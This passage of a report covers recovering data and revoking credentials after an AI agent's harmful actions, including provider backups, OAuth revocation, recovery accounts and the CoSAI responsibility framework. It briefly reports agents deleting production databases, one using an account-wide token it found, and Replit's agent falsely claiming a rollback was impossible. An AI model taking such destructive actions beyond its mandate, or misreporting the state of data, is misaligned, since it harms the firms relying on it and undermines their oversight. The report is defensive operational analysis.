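Railway has since extended its 48-hour wait to deletions made through the API and to the deletion of a volume's backups. If an agent did the same thing today, Crane could undo it himself in the dashboard. This is probably the most useful change to come out of the incident, because the party with the strongest reason to restore the data can now do so.

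### What a provider will restore, and for how long

According to Abdelwahab and Railway's documentation, *Backups*, a Railway customer can now count on the following copies. The daily, weekly and monthly backups exist only if the customer has turned them on.

| Copy | How long Railway keeps it | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted volume | 48 hours | The customer |
| Daily backup | 6 days | The customer |
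| Weekly backup | 27 days | The customer |
| Monthly backup | 89 days | The customer |
| Disaster backup | No period given | Railway's staff |

These periods are more than long enough for a deletion that takes the whole business offline, since somebody will notice within the hour, but they leave less room for a mistake that goes unnoticed. If an agent starts entering wrong prices and the firm discovers it 10 days later, the oldest daily backup is 6 days old and already contains wrong prices. The firm has to use a weekly backup, and the newest one without the mistake may have been made up to 7 days before the mistake began. If the discovery takes 30 days, only a monthly backup is old enough, and it may predate the mistake by up to 30 days. The longer a firm takes to notice, the older its best usable backup is, and the more good work it has to merge back in.

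Railway's disaster backup seems to solve this problem, since Railway makes it without being asked. In a May 2026 support thread, a Railway customer reported that a command had deleted all the tables in the main part of a live database with booking, customer and financial records (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The dashboard showed no backups. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster backups in the same way.

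The answer was no. According to the reply pinned as the thread's solution, PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, and Railway has safeguards for events like that in its own infrastructure. This customer's volume was intact. A valid user command had deleted the data inside the database, and Railway could not roll back individual commands. The customer accepted the distinction and kept trying to rebuild the tables from the database's log, but complained that Abdelwahab's post had implied that Railway protects against more than it does.

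It is unclear from the pinned reply whether Railway had an older copy of the whole volume. Such a copy would contain the tables, so nobody would need to roll back the single command. The safeguard may only delay the erasure of deleted volumes, in which case it can't help with a volume that still exists.

Either way, PocketOS's rescue is an unreliable precedent. The hypothetical rental agent changed 400 records through ordinary, permitted commands, which is presumably closer to most of what agents do to business data than deleting a disk is. By the reasoning in the pinned reply, a host would treat the 400 cancellations as the customer's own valid actions, and the firm would recover only what was in its own backups.

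### Three other losses

In February 2026, DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, lost the database that held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev had switched laptops and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing system as absent and began to build a second one.

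Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current one with it, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything the file listed. Because the old file listed the real system, the command deleted the database at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and, to his surprise, its automatic snapshots.

The AWS console showed that a nightly backup had run at 2 a.m., but Grigorev found no snapshot he could open. Around midnight, an hour after the loss, he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill and under which AWS promises to respond within an hour when a live system is down. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. An engineer then had to pass the case to an internal team, which made the snapshot visible again about 24 hours after the deletion.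 The answers table in the restored database had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported that AWS support helped him recover the data.

AWS used a hidden copy to reverse a customer's own mistake, although its systems had received a clear request to delete everything. Nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that AWS had promised to do this, and he says he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. The 10% he paid got him a faster answer, but no guarantee that AWS would restore the data.

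Afterwards Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that it works. This test is useful because restores can fail. In another Railway support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer's backups were safe, but each restore attempt created a new volume that never connected to the database. The system then deleted the volume, and the customer had to wait for Railway's engineers.

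In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's platform had a copy that Lemkin could restore himself, so the only obstacle was the agent's false answer. An agent generally can't see the copies that a provider keeps, so a firm shouldn't accept its word that data is gone or safe.

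In the last case, TV4, a Swedish broadcaster, found that a person, not an AI agent, had mistakenly deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that a backup had failed (Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). On October 14, 2026, before TV4 investigated, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that a production company let an AI agent into the server holding the season and that the agent deleted all of it. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about AI involvement (Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The premiere had been five weeks away (Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

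The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere into 2027. This report classes re-editing as compensation because nobody can restore the original edit. Of the four cases, this is the only one without a usable copy of what was lost, and a human caused the loss. Recovery would have been just as hard if the first reports about the cause had been right.

| Case | How things looked at first | Who held the usable copy |
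|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The backups had gone with the volume | Railway, out of the customer's reach |
| DataTalks.Club | The snapshots had gone with the database | AWS, out of the customer's reach |
| Replit | A rollback was impossible | Replit, within the customer's reach |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | An AI agent had deleted the edit | Nobody, though the raw footage survived |

These cases come from news reports and voluntary accounts, and a founder who never recovered the data may be less keen to publish, so we can't tell from them how often a hidden copy exists. They do suggest that it's worth asking the provider quickly before giving up, since hidden copies also expire.

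### Restoring one customer from a shared system

In the cases so far, the customer had a disk or a database to itself. Many business services instead store the records of thousands of customers together. To restore one customer's records, the host has to load the old copy somewhere separate, find that customer's records, and write them into the live system without disturbing the rest. Restoring the whole database to Thursday night would erase Friday's work for every other customer.

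In April 2022, Atlassian, the maker of the project-tracking software Jira, had to restore the sites of hundreds of customers from backups. No AI agent was involved. One team asked another to remove an old app from customers' sites, but sent the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion tool accepted both kinds without a warning and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes, according to Atlassian's (2022) review of the outage. The first customers got their sites back three days later, and the last waited up to 14 days.

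Atlassian's backups were good enough that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. It also had practice in restoring a single site. At the time, it kept backups for 30 days and had a routine for restoring data that customers' administrators had deleted by accident, according to Information Age (2022). But it hadn't automated restoring a large group of customers to a live environment without affecting the others, as one of its executives explained in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

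The engineers' first method had about 70 steps, most of which had to happen in order. They created a new site for each deleted one. The old site's data had been spread across different products and services, so nobody could copy it back as a whole, and each product or service had to restore its own part. The new site also had new identifiers, so the engineers had to update the many systems that had stored the old ones in their records. This was especially awkward for apps made by other companies.

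The deletion also removed some of the customers' contact details. Atlassian, which held the backups, could not immediately reach the people it needed to inform, and those customers could not file support tickets in the normal way. To guard against this, the rental firm should keep its host's emergency contact and its own account details outside the host's system.

By its own account, Atlassian met its *recovery point objective*, which is how fresh the restored data should be, but missed its *recovery time objective*, which is how soon the customer should have the data back. Both measures are useful to any customer, since a provider that advertises how fresh its restored data will be may still be slow to restore it.

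Hosts plan for problems at one customer at a time, but the outage suggests that agents could cause problems for many at once. If a vendor releases a faulty update to an agent that hundreds of firms use with the same host, they could all need the host's help in the same week, and a recovery that normally takes hours might take much longer. None of the cases here involves such an incident, but the dependence on a few vendors and models makes it plausible.

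Atlassian's main remedy, like Railway's four years later, was soft deletion, which it promised across all its systems. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that fewer services could now carry out deletions and that a delay before deleting a site was coming.

### A copy outside the provider

A provider can also lose a customer's data or shut the customer out. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, had its systems in a private cloud at Google. Google's staff set up that cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system therefore gave the cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended in spring 2024. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sends one only when a customer asks for a deletion (Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024)).

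UniSuper had kept duplicates in two locations to protect against outages, but the deletion removed both. Such a duplicate, called a *replica*, is meant to match the original at all times, so it protects against a fire but not against a mistaken command. UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which reduced the data loss and made the restoration much easier, according to UniSuper's joint statement with Google (2024).

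The outside backup clearly helped UniSuper restore its services, but it may not have been the only copy left. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concluded that UniSuper could restore its services only because of that backup, and this is how people usually tell the story. According to Google's later account, however, the deletion affected one private cloud in one region, and backups in Google's own storage service in that region survived. Google credits those backups, together with third-party backup software, with speeding up the restoration. UniSuper's page now links to this account as a clarification of the joint statement.

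In both versions, the data was saved by a copy that did not depend on the deleted cloud. A copy in a different storage service at the same provider can be enough, as it was in Google's version. A copy at a second provider protects against more, because it also survives if the customer loses the whole account.

On May 19, 2026, less than a month after Railway had rescued PocketOS, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's own account (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Google restored the account within about ten minutes of Railway finding the cause, but the disks, servers and network each needed separate recovery, and the outage lasted about eight hours. For more than four of those hours, Railway's customers could not use the dashboard, where they would have gone to restore a backup. Some of them may not have known that Google was involved.

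One Railway customer's database would not start after the outage. The customer believed that Railway's AI agent had swapped the disk for an empty one, and waited a week for a proper answer (siriuswitje (2026), in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). Railway replied that the data was still on the disk and only the database's log was damaged. Its staff advised making a backup before attempting the repair, but the customer could not because their cheap plan did not include backups.

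A firm that keeps an outside copy has to pay for it, protect another store of customers' personal data, and check that the copy works. It also has to keep the copy's credentials away from the agent, or one bad decision by the agent could delete both copies. The copy contains only data, not a working system. UniSuper had backups, but its members still could not log in for about two weeks while staff rebuilt the network settings and applications around the data.

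The rental firm could export its bookings to a second provider every night at little cost, and would then have a record of the 400 bookings. Staff could use that record to call the weekend's customers on Saturday morning without the database host's help. Restoring the bookings to the database would still require an account with permission to change it.

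## Credentials: who can stop the agent and who can still repair the damage

The rental firm's agent has permission to change bookings, which is how it was able to cancel 400 of them. It gets that permission from a *credential*, the password, key or token that a person or program presents to a system to get in. *Revoking* a credential means cancelling it so that the agent can no longer use it. This is an obvious way to stop an agent, but it can take a while when several companies are involved, and it can lock out the people who need to fix the bookings.

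### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's own login. According to IDPro, an association of identity specialists, websites did something similar before tokens became common. A site would ask for a user's password to another site, store it, and log in as the user. An agent with the manager's login can do whatever the manager can, and the log shows the manager's name whichever of them acted. If the manager cancelled one booking by hand that Friday and the agent cancelled 400, the log would show 401 cancellations by the manager.

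A firm can also give the agent a long-lived key, which the system provider generates at the firm's request and which works until someone deletes it. The account-wide token that PocketOS's agent found was such a key. The log usually shows the name of the key or its account, so two agents that share a key look like one agent.

The third way is a delegated token under OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The user logs in to the system provider, sees what the program is asking for, and agrees. The provider's *authorization server*, the software that issues tokens, then gives the program a token with a *scope* (what the token allows) and an expiry time. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the program often gets two tokens. The program presents the *access token* with each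 request and, when it expires, uses the *refresh token* to get a new one. An agent can therefore work for months on access tokens that each last an hour.

| Access | Who issues it | Who can revoke it | Whose name is usually in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The firm, or the system provider that holds the account | The firm's administrator or the system provider | The employee's |
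| Long-lived key | The system provider | The firm's administrator or the system provider | The key's or the account's |
| Delegated token | The system provider | The user or administrator, the system provider, and sometimes the agent vendor | The connected program's, or that of the user who agreed |

The model provider is not in the table because it normally has no say over credentials for the firm's other systems.

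Railway offers several of these options: tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, as well as OAuth. Abdelwahab adds that an agent can connect through Railway's MCP server with short-lived tokens that cover only the workspaces and projects the user selects. This leaves no token in a file for another agent to find.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and regularly checking it against the agents that are running. They also advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. At the rental firm, giving the agent its own identity would have distinguished its cancellations from the staff's and saved hours on Saturday. The log would still have listed the agent's cancellations as permitted actions, as it does in one of the agencies' scenarios,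 where an attacker acts through a trusted agent.

### Revoking access across companies

Suppose the rental firm wants to cut off its agent, which has OAuth tokens for the firm's email, its payment company and its customer database. Leaving aside who may give the order, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Someone at the firm lists every system the agent can reach.
2. The firm asks all three system providers to cancel the agent's access, either in their dashboards or through an *identity provider*, a service that logs the firm's users in to many other systems.
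3. Each provider cancels the refresh token, so that the agent can't get new access tokens.
4. Each provider cancels the current access token, if it can.
5. The firm checks all three logs for anything the agent did after the cancellation.

Providers have no common format for the request in the second step. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft that was valid until August 29, 2026, proposes one. A security tool or identity provider would send each authorization server one authenticated request to cancel all of a user's tokens. The server would have to cancel the refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also cancel the access tokens, but it could report success without doing so.

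Even for the tokens the server does cancel, the success reply means only that the work has begun. The draft allows a later message to confirm that the work is finished, but providers don't have to send it. The rental firm could therefore receive three success replies while its agent was still cancelling bookings, so it needs the check in the fifth step.

The request also applies to a user rather than to one program. This is what the firm wants if the agent has its own identity, but when the agent uses the manager's login, the request logs the manager out everywhere, just when the firm needs someone who knows the bookings.

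### Why some tokens outlive their revocation

Whether a provider can cancel an access token depends on how its systems check tokens. The system looks up a *reference token* in a central record, so if the provider deletes the record, the token fails the next time the agent uses it. A *self-contained token* carries its own permissions and expiry time, protected by a digital signature. The system checks only the signature and expiry time, without contacting anyone, so it keeps accepting a cancelled token until it expires. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, notes that for this reason OAuth's existing revocation standard doesn't necessarily work on signed tokens.

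If a service checks only a self-contained token's signature and expiry date, it will accept the token until it expires, even if the token has been revoked.

Providers accept this weakness because self-contained tokens are fast and don't require every system to contact a central server. NIST describes central session records as typically more secure, but usually impractical when the systems belong to different organizations. Tokens that are harder to cancel are therefore common in settings like the rental firm's. A provider can publish a list of cancelled tokens, as Parecki notes, but this helps only if the other systems check it.

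The OpenID Foundation, which writes open standards for online identity, has a more general remedy. Its Shared Signals Framework lets one company's systems send security messages to another's in a common format. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines some of these messages, including "session revoked", for access that someone has ended, and "credential change", for a credential that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so a firm can use it for an agent.

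If the rental firm disabled the agent's account at its identity provider, the identity provider could quickly send a CAEP "session revoked" message to the database host. The host could then refuse the agent's requests even though its token had 45 minutes left. This works only if both companies support CAEP and have set up the connection beforehand, and if the host acts on the message.

The standards are new. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions in September 2025, and implementers first tested their products against them that October, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). Shortly before the test, the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF Supports National Strategy on Fraud and Scam Prevention* named Apple, Google, Cisco, SailPoint and Okta as companies already deploying Shared Signals. These companies are important for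 logging in, but the list doesn't show how many ordinary business services act on the messages, so a firm can't assume that its booking host does.

In 2026 the Foundation was still settling the minimum features that products need in order to work together. In July it put a CAEP profile for this out for final review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). On September 15 the working group decided to change the profile and restart the review. The new round requires a 15-day review, a 60-day review and the Foundation's usual 14-day vote, so the profile could not become final before mid-December 2026. Even a product that meets the July draft does not have to support every use the draft describes (OpenID Foundation, *CAEP Interoperability Profile*, 2026). For now, a firm buying from a system provider should ask which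 messages the provider accepts and how quickly it acts on them.

### How much an agent can do after the stop order

The firm can estimate the cost of a slow revocation from three numbers:

actions after the stop order = action rate × (delay in spreading the order + remaining token life)

Suppose the agent takes 10 actions a minute. The firm needs 15 minutes to get the order to the database host, and the agent's self-contained token then has 45 minutes left. The agent can take

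10 × (15 + 45) = 600

more actions. Each customer costs the rental agent three actions (a cancellation, a refund and an email), so if it had the same 60 minutes in all three systems, it could reach another 200 customers after the firm had decided to stop it.

The firm should plan for a slightly worse case, in which the agent renews a 60-minute token just before the host cancels the refresh token. The new token then has its full 60 minutes left, and the total is 10 × (15 + 60) = 750. If nobody cancels the refresh token, the agent can keep renewing its access and the total has no upper limit. The same is true of a long-lived key that nobody deletes.

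Shorter token lifetimes help up to a point. With 5 minutes of token life left instead of 45, the first total falls from 600 actions to 200. The delay in spreading the order accounts for 150 of those 200, so shortening the lifetime further would prevent at most another 50. At that stage, the firm would gain more from having the right contact details and a practiced routine. With very short lifetimes, the agent also stops working whenever the authorization server is unavailable.

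The formula assumes that the agent works at a steady rate and has enough work left to do. It also gives one number for what may be three different cut-off times. Suppose the payment company uses reference tokens and cuts the agent off after 15 minutes, while the booking token lasts the full 60. For the remaining 45 minutes, the agent can keep cancelling bookings without refunding anyone, unless its designers made it stop after a failed refund.

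Whoever runs an agent's software can also stop the agent by shutting it down, which is likely to be faster than revocation for a simple mistake. But if the vendor runs the software, the firm may have only the vendor's word that every copy has stopped. And if someone has stolen the token, shutting down the agent won't stop the thief, who can use the token without it.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, hundreds of organizations had to cut off Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, at about the same time. Many customers had connected Drift, which is sold by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An intruder stole Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to copy Salesforce data from more than 700 organizations, according to SC Media. No agent had made a mistake, but customers still had to work out who could revoke which access.

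*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder copied Salesforce data from August 8 until at least August 18. Salesloft noticed the problem on August 20 and worked with Salesforce that day to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The exposure formula therefore matters little for the Salesforce tokens, because the companies reported no thefts with them after the revocation. Better revocation would not have shortened the 12 days it took to notice the thefts.

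The rest of the response took over two weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| From August 25 | Cloudflare, a customer | Disabled Drift's account and replaced credentials for its other connected services |
| August 27 | Salesloft | Asked customers to revoke the API keys they managed themselves |
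| August 28 | Google | Revoked tokens for Drift Email and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| August 28 | Salesforce | Disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot |
| By August 31 | Salesforce | Disabled all of Salesloft's other connections to Salesforce |
| September 5 | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |

The sequence of events comes mainly from the notices Salesloft posted on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and from accounts by Google's investigators and Cloudflare. Many of the notices are undated, but PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift* gives dates for several of them.

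OAuth worked quite well here because Salesloft could cancel the tokens for all its customers centrally, without waiting for hundreds of administrators to act. It could not revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to log in to each service and revoke the key themselves, and Salesloft was still reminding them to do so on September 5. Salesloft's central position also made the theft so large, since it held working tokens for hundreds of firms.

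The first notice was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers on August 20 that they weren't affected unless they had connected Drift to Salesforce, so a customer that relied on the notice would have had no reason to check its email accounts. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used some on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

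Cloudflare (2025), an affected customer, reports that the intruder last copied its data on August 17. Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, before anyone had told Cloudflare that its data was involved. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23, and it began its wider response on August 25.

Revoking Drift's access did nothing about the stolen copies. They included the text of support cases, where some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted passwords and keys. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Because it had issued these tokens, it could replace them, and it did so between August 26 and 29. It saw no suspicious activity with them. Only the customers, some of whom may never have heard of Drift, could change passwords to other companies' systems. Cloudflare could only warn them, and it notified all those affected on September 2, 16 days after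 the theft.

An agent could cause the same kind of damage without an intruder. If the rental agent emailed a file of customers' details to the wrong address, the firm could revoke the agent's email access within a minute, but the recipient would still have the file.

### Keeping a way back in

Cutting off access can create more repair work. When Salesforce disabled Salesloft's other connections as a precaution, Clari/Salesloft had no evidence that anyone had misused them. Customers could still use both products, but changes in one no longer reached the other. Several of Salesloft's own AI agents kept working, using the last data Salesforce had sent. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce restored the main connection in early September, but not Drift's. Salesloft's staff then had to contact customers and help them reconcile the two sets of records before turning synchronization back on.

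Salesforce's caution was reasonable, since the company could not yet know how far the intruder had got. A firm whose agent has simply made a mistake has less reason to cut off all access at once, because no attacker has the agent's credential and that credential may be the only one that can do the repairs.

Suppose the rental firm set up its agent in a hurry, and only the agent's account can reinstate bookings through the database host's tools. The firm's staff have read-only access. On Saturday morning the firm revokes the agent's credentials. This stops the cancellations, but the firm can no longer reverse the ones already made. Recovery software such as RAC, which calls a compensating tool for each of the agent's actions, would also fail if it used the revoked token.

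The firm could avoid this with a *recovery account*, a separate identity that can repair the agent's work and that stays active when the firm revokes the agent's access. It would need permissions in all three systems:

| System | What the agent could do | What the recovery account needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Cancel bookings | Read the old bookings and reinstate them |
| Payment company | Issue refunds | See which refunds went out and request new payments |
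| Email | Send messages | Find the messages and send corrections from an address customers recognize |

The recovery account must not depend on the agent's credentials or on the login of the manager whose access the agent borrowed. The agent must not be able to read the recovery account's password, and the firm should check that a single "revoke everything" request can't disable the recovery account along with the agent. Someone should also test the account occasionally on a real booking, because permissions change and an unused key may have expired. Giving the account its own name in the log also lets staff tell the agent's changes from the repairs.

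A reasonable argument against having a separate account for reversing the agent's work is that it would attract thieves, since it can change bookings and handle money in several systems and hardly anyone looks at it. The firm can reduce the risk by leaving the account without a working credential until two people approve one that lasts a few hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach, "just-in-time" credentials, for agents' high-impact actions. They also recommend that people be able to reverse an agent's work after a task, but they don't mention a separate account for this.

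If setting up a recovery account is too much work, the firm can at least revoke the agent's access in stages. It can first ask the vendor to pause the agent, remove the agent's permission to cancel bookings and issue refunds, and save the logs and refund numbers. Once another account can reinstate a booking, the firm can revoke the agent's remaining permissions. But if someone may have stolen the credential, the firm should revoke it immediately and accept a slower repair.

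The delay matters because the retention window keeps running while the firm is locked out. In the earlier example of the deleted bookings, a firm with standing approval needed 42 hours to recover them from a copy that the host kept for 48. If the firm had revoked the only account from which the host accepted requests and needed 8 hours to set up another, it would have reached the copy after 50 hours, 2 hours after the host deleted it.

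## What shared-responsibility models assign, and what they leave out

The rental firm can set up a recovery account, but it can't make its database host keep old copies of the bookings or restore them. To find out whether the host has to do either, the firm would probably start with the host's *shared-responsibility model*, a published table or text that lists the provider's duties and the customer's. Cloud companies have published such models for years. Several organizations have since written versions for AI, and two from 2026 deal with agents directly.

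### The cloud model

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security between AWS and the customer. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that its services run on, which it calls security "of" the cloud. The customer protects whatever it puts in the cloud and decides who can access it, which is security "in" the cloud.

The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service. On EC2, which provides virtual servers (infrastructure as a service), the customer patches the operating system, installs applications and configures the firewall. On DynamoDB, a managed database, AWS runs the operating system and the database software, while the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions. A company that sells a finished application (software as a service) usually runs the application too, and platform as a service falls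 in between. In all cases, the customer decides who may log in and what they may change. Under this model, the rental firm is responsible for having let its agent cancel any booking at any branch.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model for Resiliency* makes the customer responsible for backup, versioning and replication of its data, even on managed services such as DynamoDB, where AWS runs the operating system. AWS undertakes to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the services available, so the customer can expect to reach its database on Saturday morning, but it may still find 400 bookings cancelled. AWS recommends spreading a database over several data centers to protect against power outages and earthquakes, but that wouldn't help here, because the cancellations would be copied to every replica.

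It makes sense to leave backups with the customer, because AWS cannot tell a mistaken cancellation from an intended one, and only the customer knows how much data loss it can tolerate and how long its mistakes take to notice. But the model describes what AWS owes its customers, and AWS may be able to do more. For example, AWS restored DataTalks.Club's database even though its model made backups the customer's responsibility.

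The model also covers only two parties, AWS and its customer. If the rental firm's host rents its servers from AWS, the host is the customer and is responsible for backups under AWS's model. The model doesn't cover whether the host owes the rental firm anything. SiliconANGLE similarly argues that the cloud divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

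AWS nevertheless applies the two-party model to agents. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's platform for running agents, repeats the division between security "of" and "in" the cloud. It adds that customers are responsible for the sensitivity of their data, their company's requirements and the relevant laws. It doesn't mention reversing an agent's actions, so a customer would have to fall back on the general rule that customers are responsible for their own backups.

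### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in May 2026. Earlier shared-responsibility models for AI, including one Microsoft published in 2024, had three layers: platform, application and usage. According to CoSAI, these models recognize only two kinds of party and don't address the boundaries of agent systems. CoSAI widened the usage layer to cover business rules and regulation, and added layers for information and the AI model's supply chain.

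| Layer | What it covers | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Business rules, policies and legal compliance | The rule on which bookings the agent may cancel |
| AI Information | The data that AI can reach, and who governs it | The customer records that the agent can read |
| AI Application | The product built around the model, with its guardrails and connections | The support agent and its tools |
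| AI Platform | The services that host and run models and agents | The servers where the agent runs |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model that the agent uses |

CoSAI combines the layers with four operating models. The customer can buy a finished AI product, build its own on a managed AI platform, build agents on a specialized agent platform, or run everything itself on rented infrastructure. The customer's duties grow in roughly that order. On an agent platform, for example, the customer defines what the agents do, chooses their tools and writes the policy for when a person should override them. The provider supplies the software that coordinates the agents, a catalog of tools, and the mechanism for overriding the agents. The rental firm bought a finished agent, so the vendor is responsible for most of the technical work.

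CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The accountable party answers for the result, while a responsible party does the work, and several parties can support it. The rule is meant to prevent the usual argument after an incident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

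The accountable party changes as an agent becomes more independent. CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5:

| Level | How the agent works | Who is accountable for its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | It gives information, or takes single steps that a person starts | The user or deploying organization |
| L2–L3 | It carries out a plan that a person has approved, or works within guardrails while a person watches | The application developer |
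| L4–L5 | It works alone, and people handle exceptions or review the results afterwards | The application developer and the agentic provider |

The *application developer* builds the product, and the *agentic provider* supplies the platform or framework it runs on. The rental firm's vendor could be both. At every level from L4 up, the deploying organization is still accountable for setting limits on what the agent may do and deciding when a person must step in.

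It makes sense to expect less of users as they see and approve less of what an agent does. But the more independent the agent, the further accountability moves from the company best placed to organize the repair. The rental agent is probably at L4, since the manager gave one instruction and nobody approved the list of 400 bookings or watched the agent work through it. Accountability would therefore lie with the vendor, which has no contract with the people who booked the cars and may have no account with the database host beyond the agent's own access.

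### Checking CoSAI's tables

Four tables in CoSAI's appendix assign individual components, such as identity management, content filtering and integration security. Each of the 17 rows names exactly one accountable party, which follows CoSAI's own rule.

The summary matrix is harder to follow. It combines the five layers with the four operating models and gives the provider and the customer an entry in each of the 20 combinations. The provider's entry is always "Provider-managed", which CoSAI defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. In 7 combinations, the customer's entry is "Customer-owned", which means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. These two definitions can't both be true of the same layer. In another 11, the customer's entry is "Shared". Only one combination, the model layer of a finished product, leaves the customer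 with no part.

CoSAI probably means that the provider manages the part of the layer it supplies. Its more detailed descriptions fit this reading. On rented infrastructure, for instance, the customer runs the operating system, the model and the guardrails, while the provider supplies computing power, storage and networking. A firm should therefore work from the detailed tables. Even these are not fully consistent with the rest, because CoSAI's list of the evidence each layer requires names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, and accountability at L4 and L5 is shared by design. These may just be inconsistencies in a first version, but in a dispute each company would cite the entry that favored it.

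None of the 17 components is backup, restoration or compensation, which is a bigger problem for a firm that needs its data back. CoSAI comes closest in its treatment of logs. It wants agents' tool calls recorded with their parameters, asks the deploying organization to decide how long to keep the records, and expects the platform provider to offer the necessary settings. These records would give the rental firm a reliable list of the 400 cancellations, but not necessarily the details of the bookings, since a cancellation's parameters may be no more than a booking number.

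The company that holds those details has no obvious place in the framework. CoSAI defines eight roles, and most of them concern building, running or governing AI. The closest to a database host is the *data provider*, which supplies data for training, testing or running AI and is responsible for the data's quality, origin, privacy and classification. Supplying data to AI is different from hosting records that an agent changes. The payment company has no role of its own either. These omissions are understandable in a framework about who is responsible for AI, since neither company needs to use AI, but the two companies hold most of what the rental firm would need on Saturday.

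CoSAI's tests cover stopping an agent but not restoring a record that the agent has changed. CoSAI wants organizations to test the human override every quarter at L2 and L3, and the kill switch monthly or after each deployment at L4 and L5. Its table of human interventions likewise runs from soft guidance to emergency shutdown. Cloud providers are supposed to supply an outside audit report, which can cover backups, and a commitment on how they handle incidents. An agent vendor could meet CoSAI's minimum evidence requirements without ever having helped a customer reverse an action.

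One of CoSAI's sample prompts, for planning a response with an AI assistant, has the same omission. It covers who owns detection, containment, eradication and lessons learned, but leaves out recovery, which security teams normally put between the last two. CoSAI uses "remediation" elsewhere, but mainly to mean repairing whichever control failed. The vendor could do that by adding a limit on bulk cancellations, and the 400 customers would still have no cars.

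CoSAI acknowledges part of this. It leaves liability, enforcement and remediation obligations to law, contracts and company policy, and tells organizations to make sure their contracts cover consequences and remedies. This is reasonable, since a published table can't bind a company that never agreed to it. But CoSAI could name who should be accountable for restoration, as it does for content filtering. This wouldn't require new layers, because its numbering scheme allows minor versions to add components.

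### Who should answer for the agent

CoSAI's best argument for dividing accountability by component is that only the company that controls a component can fix it. If the cancellation tool has no upper limit, only the vendor can add one, so making the rental firm accountable for the tool would do little to improve it.

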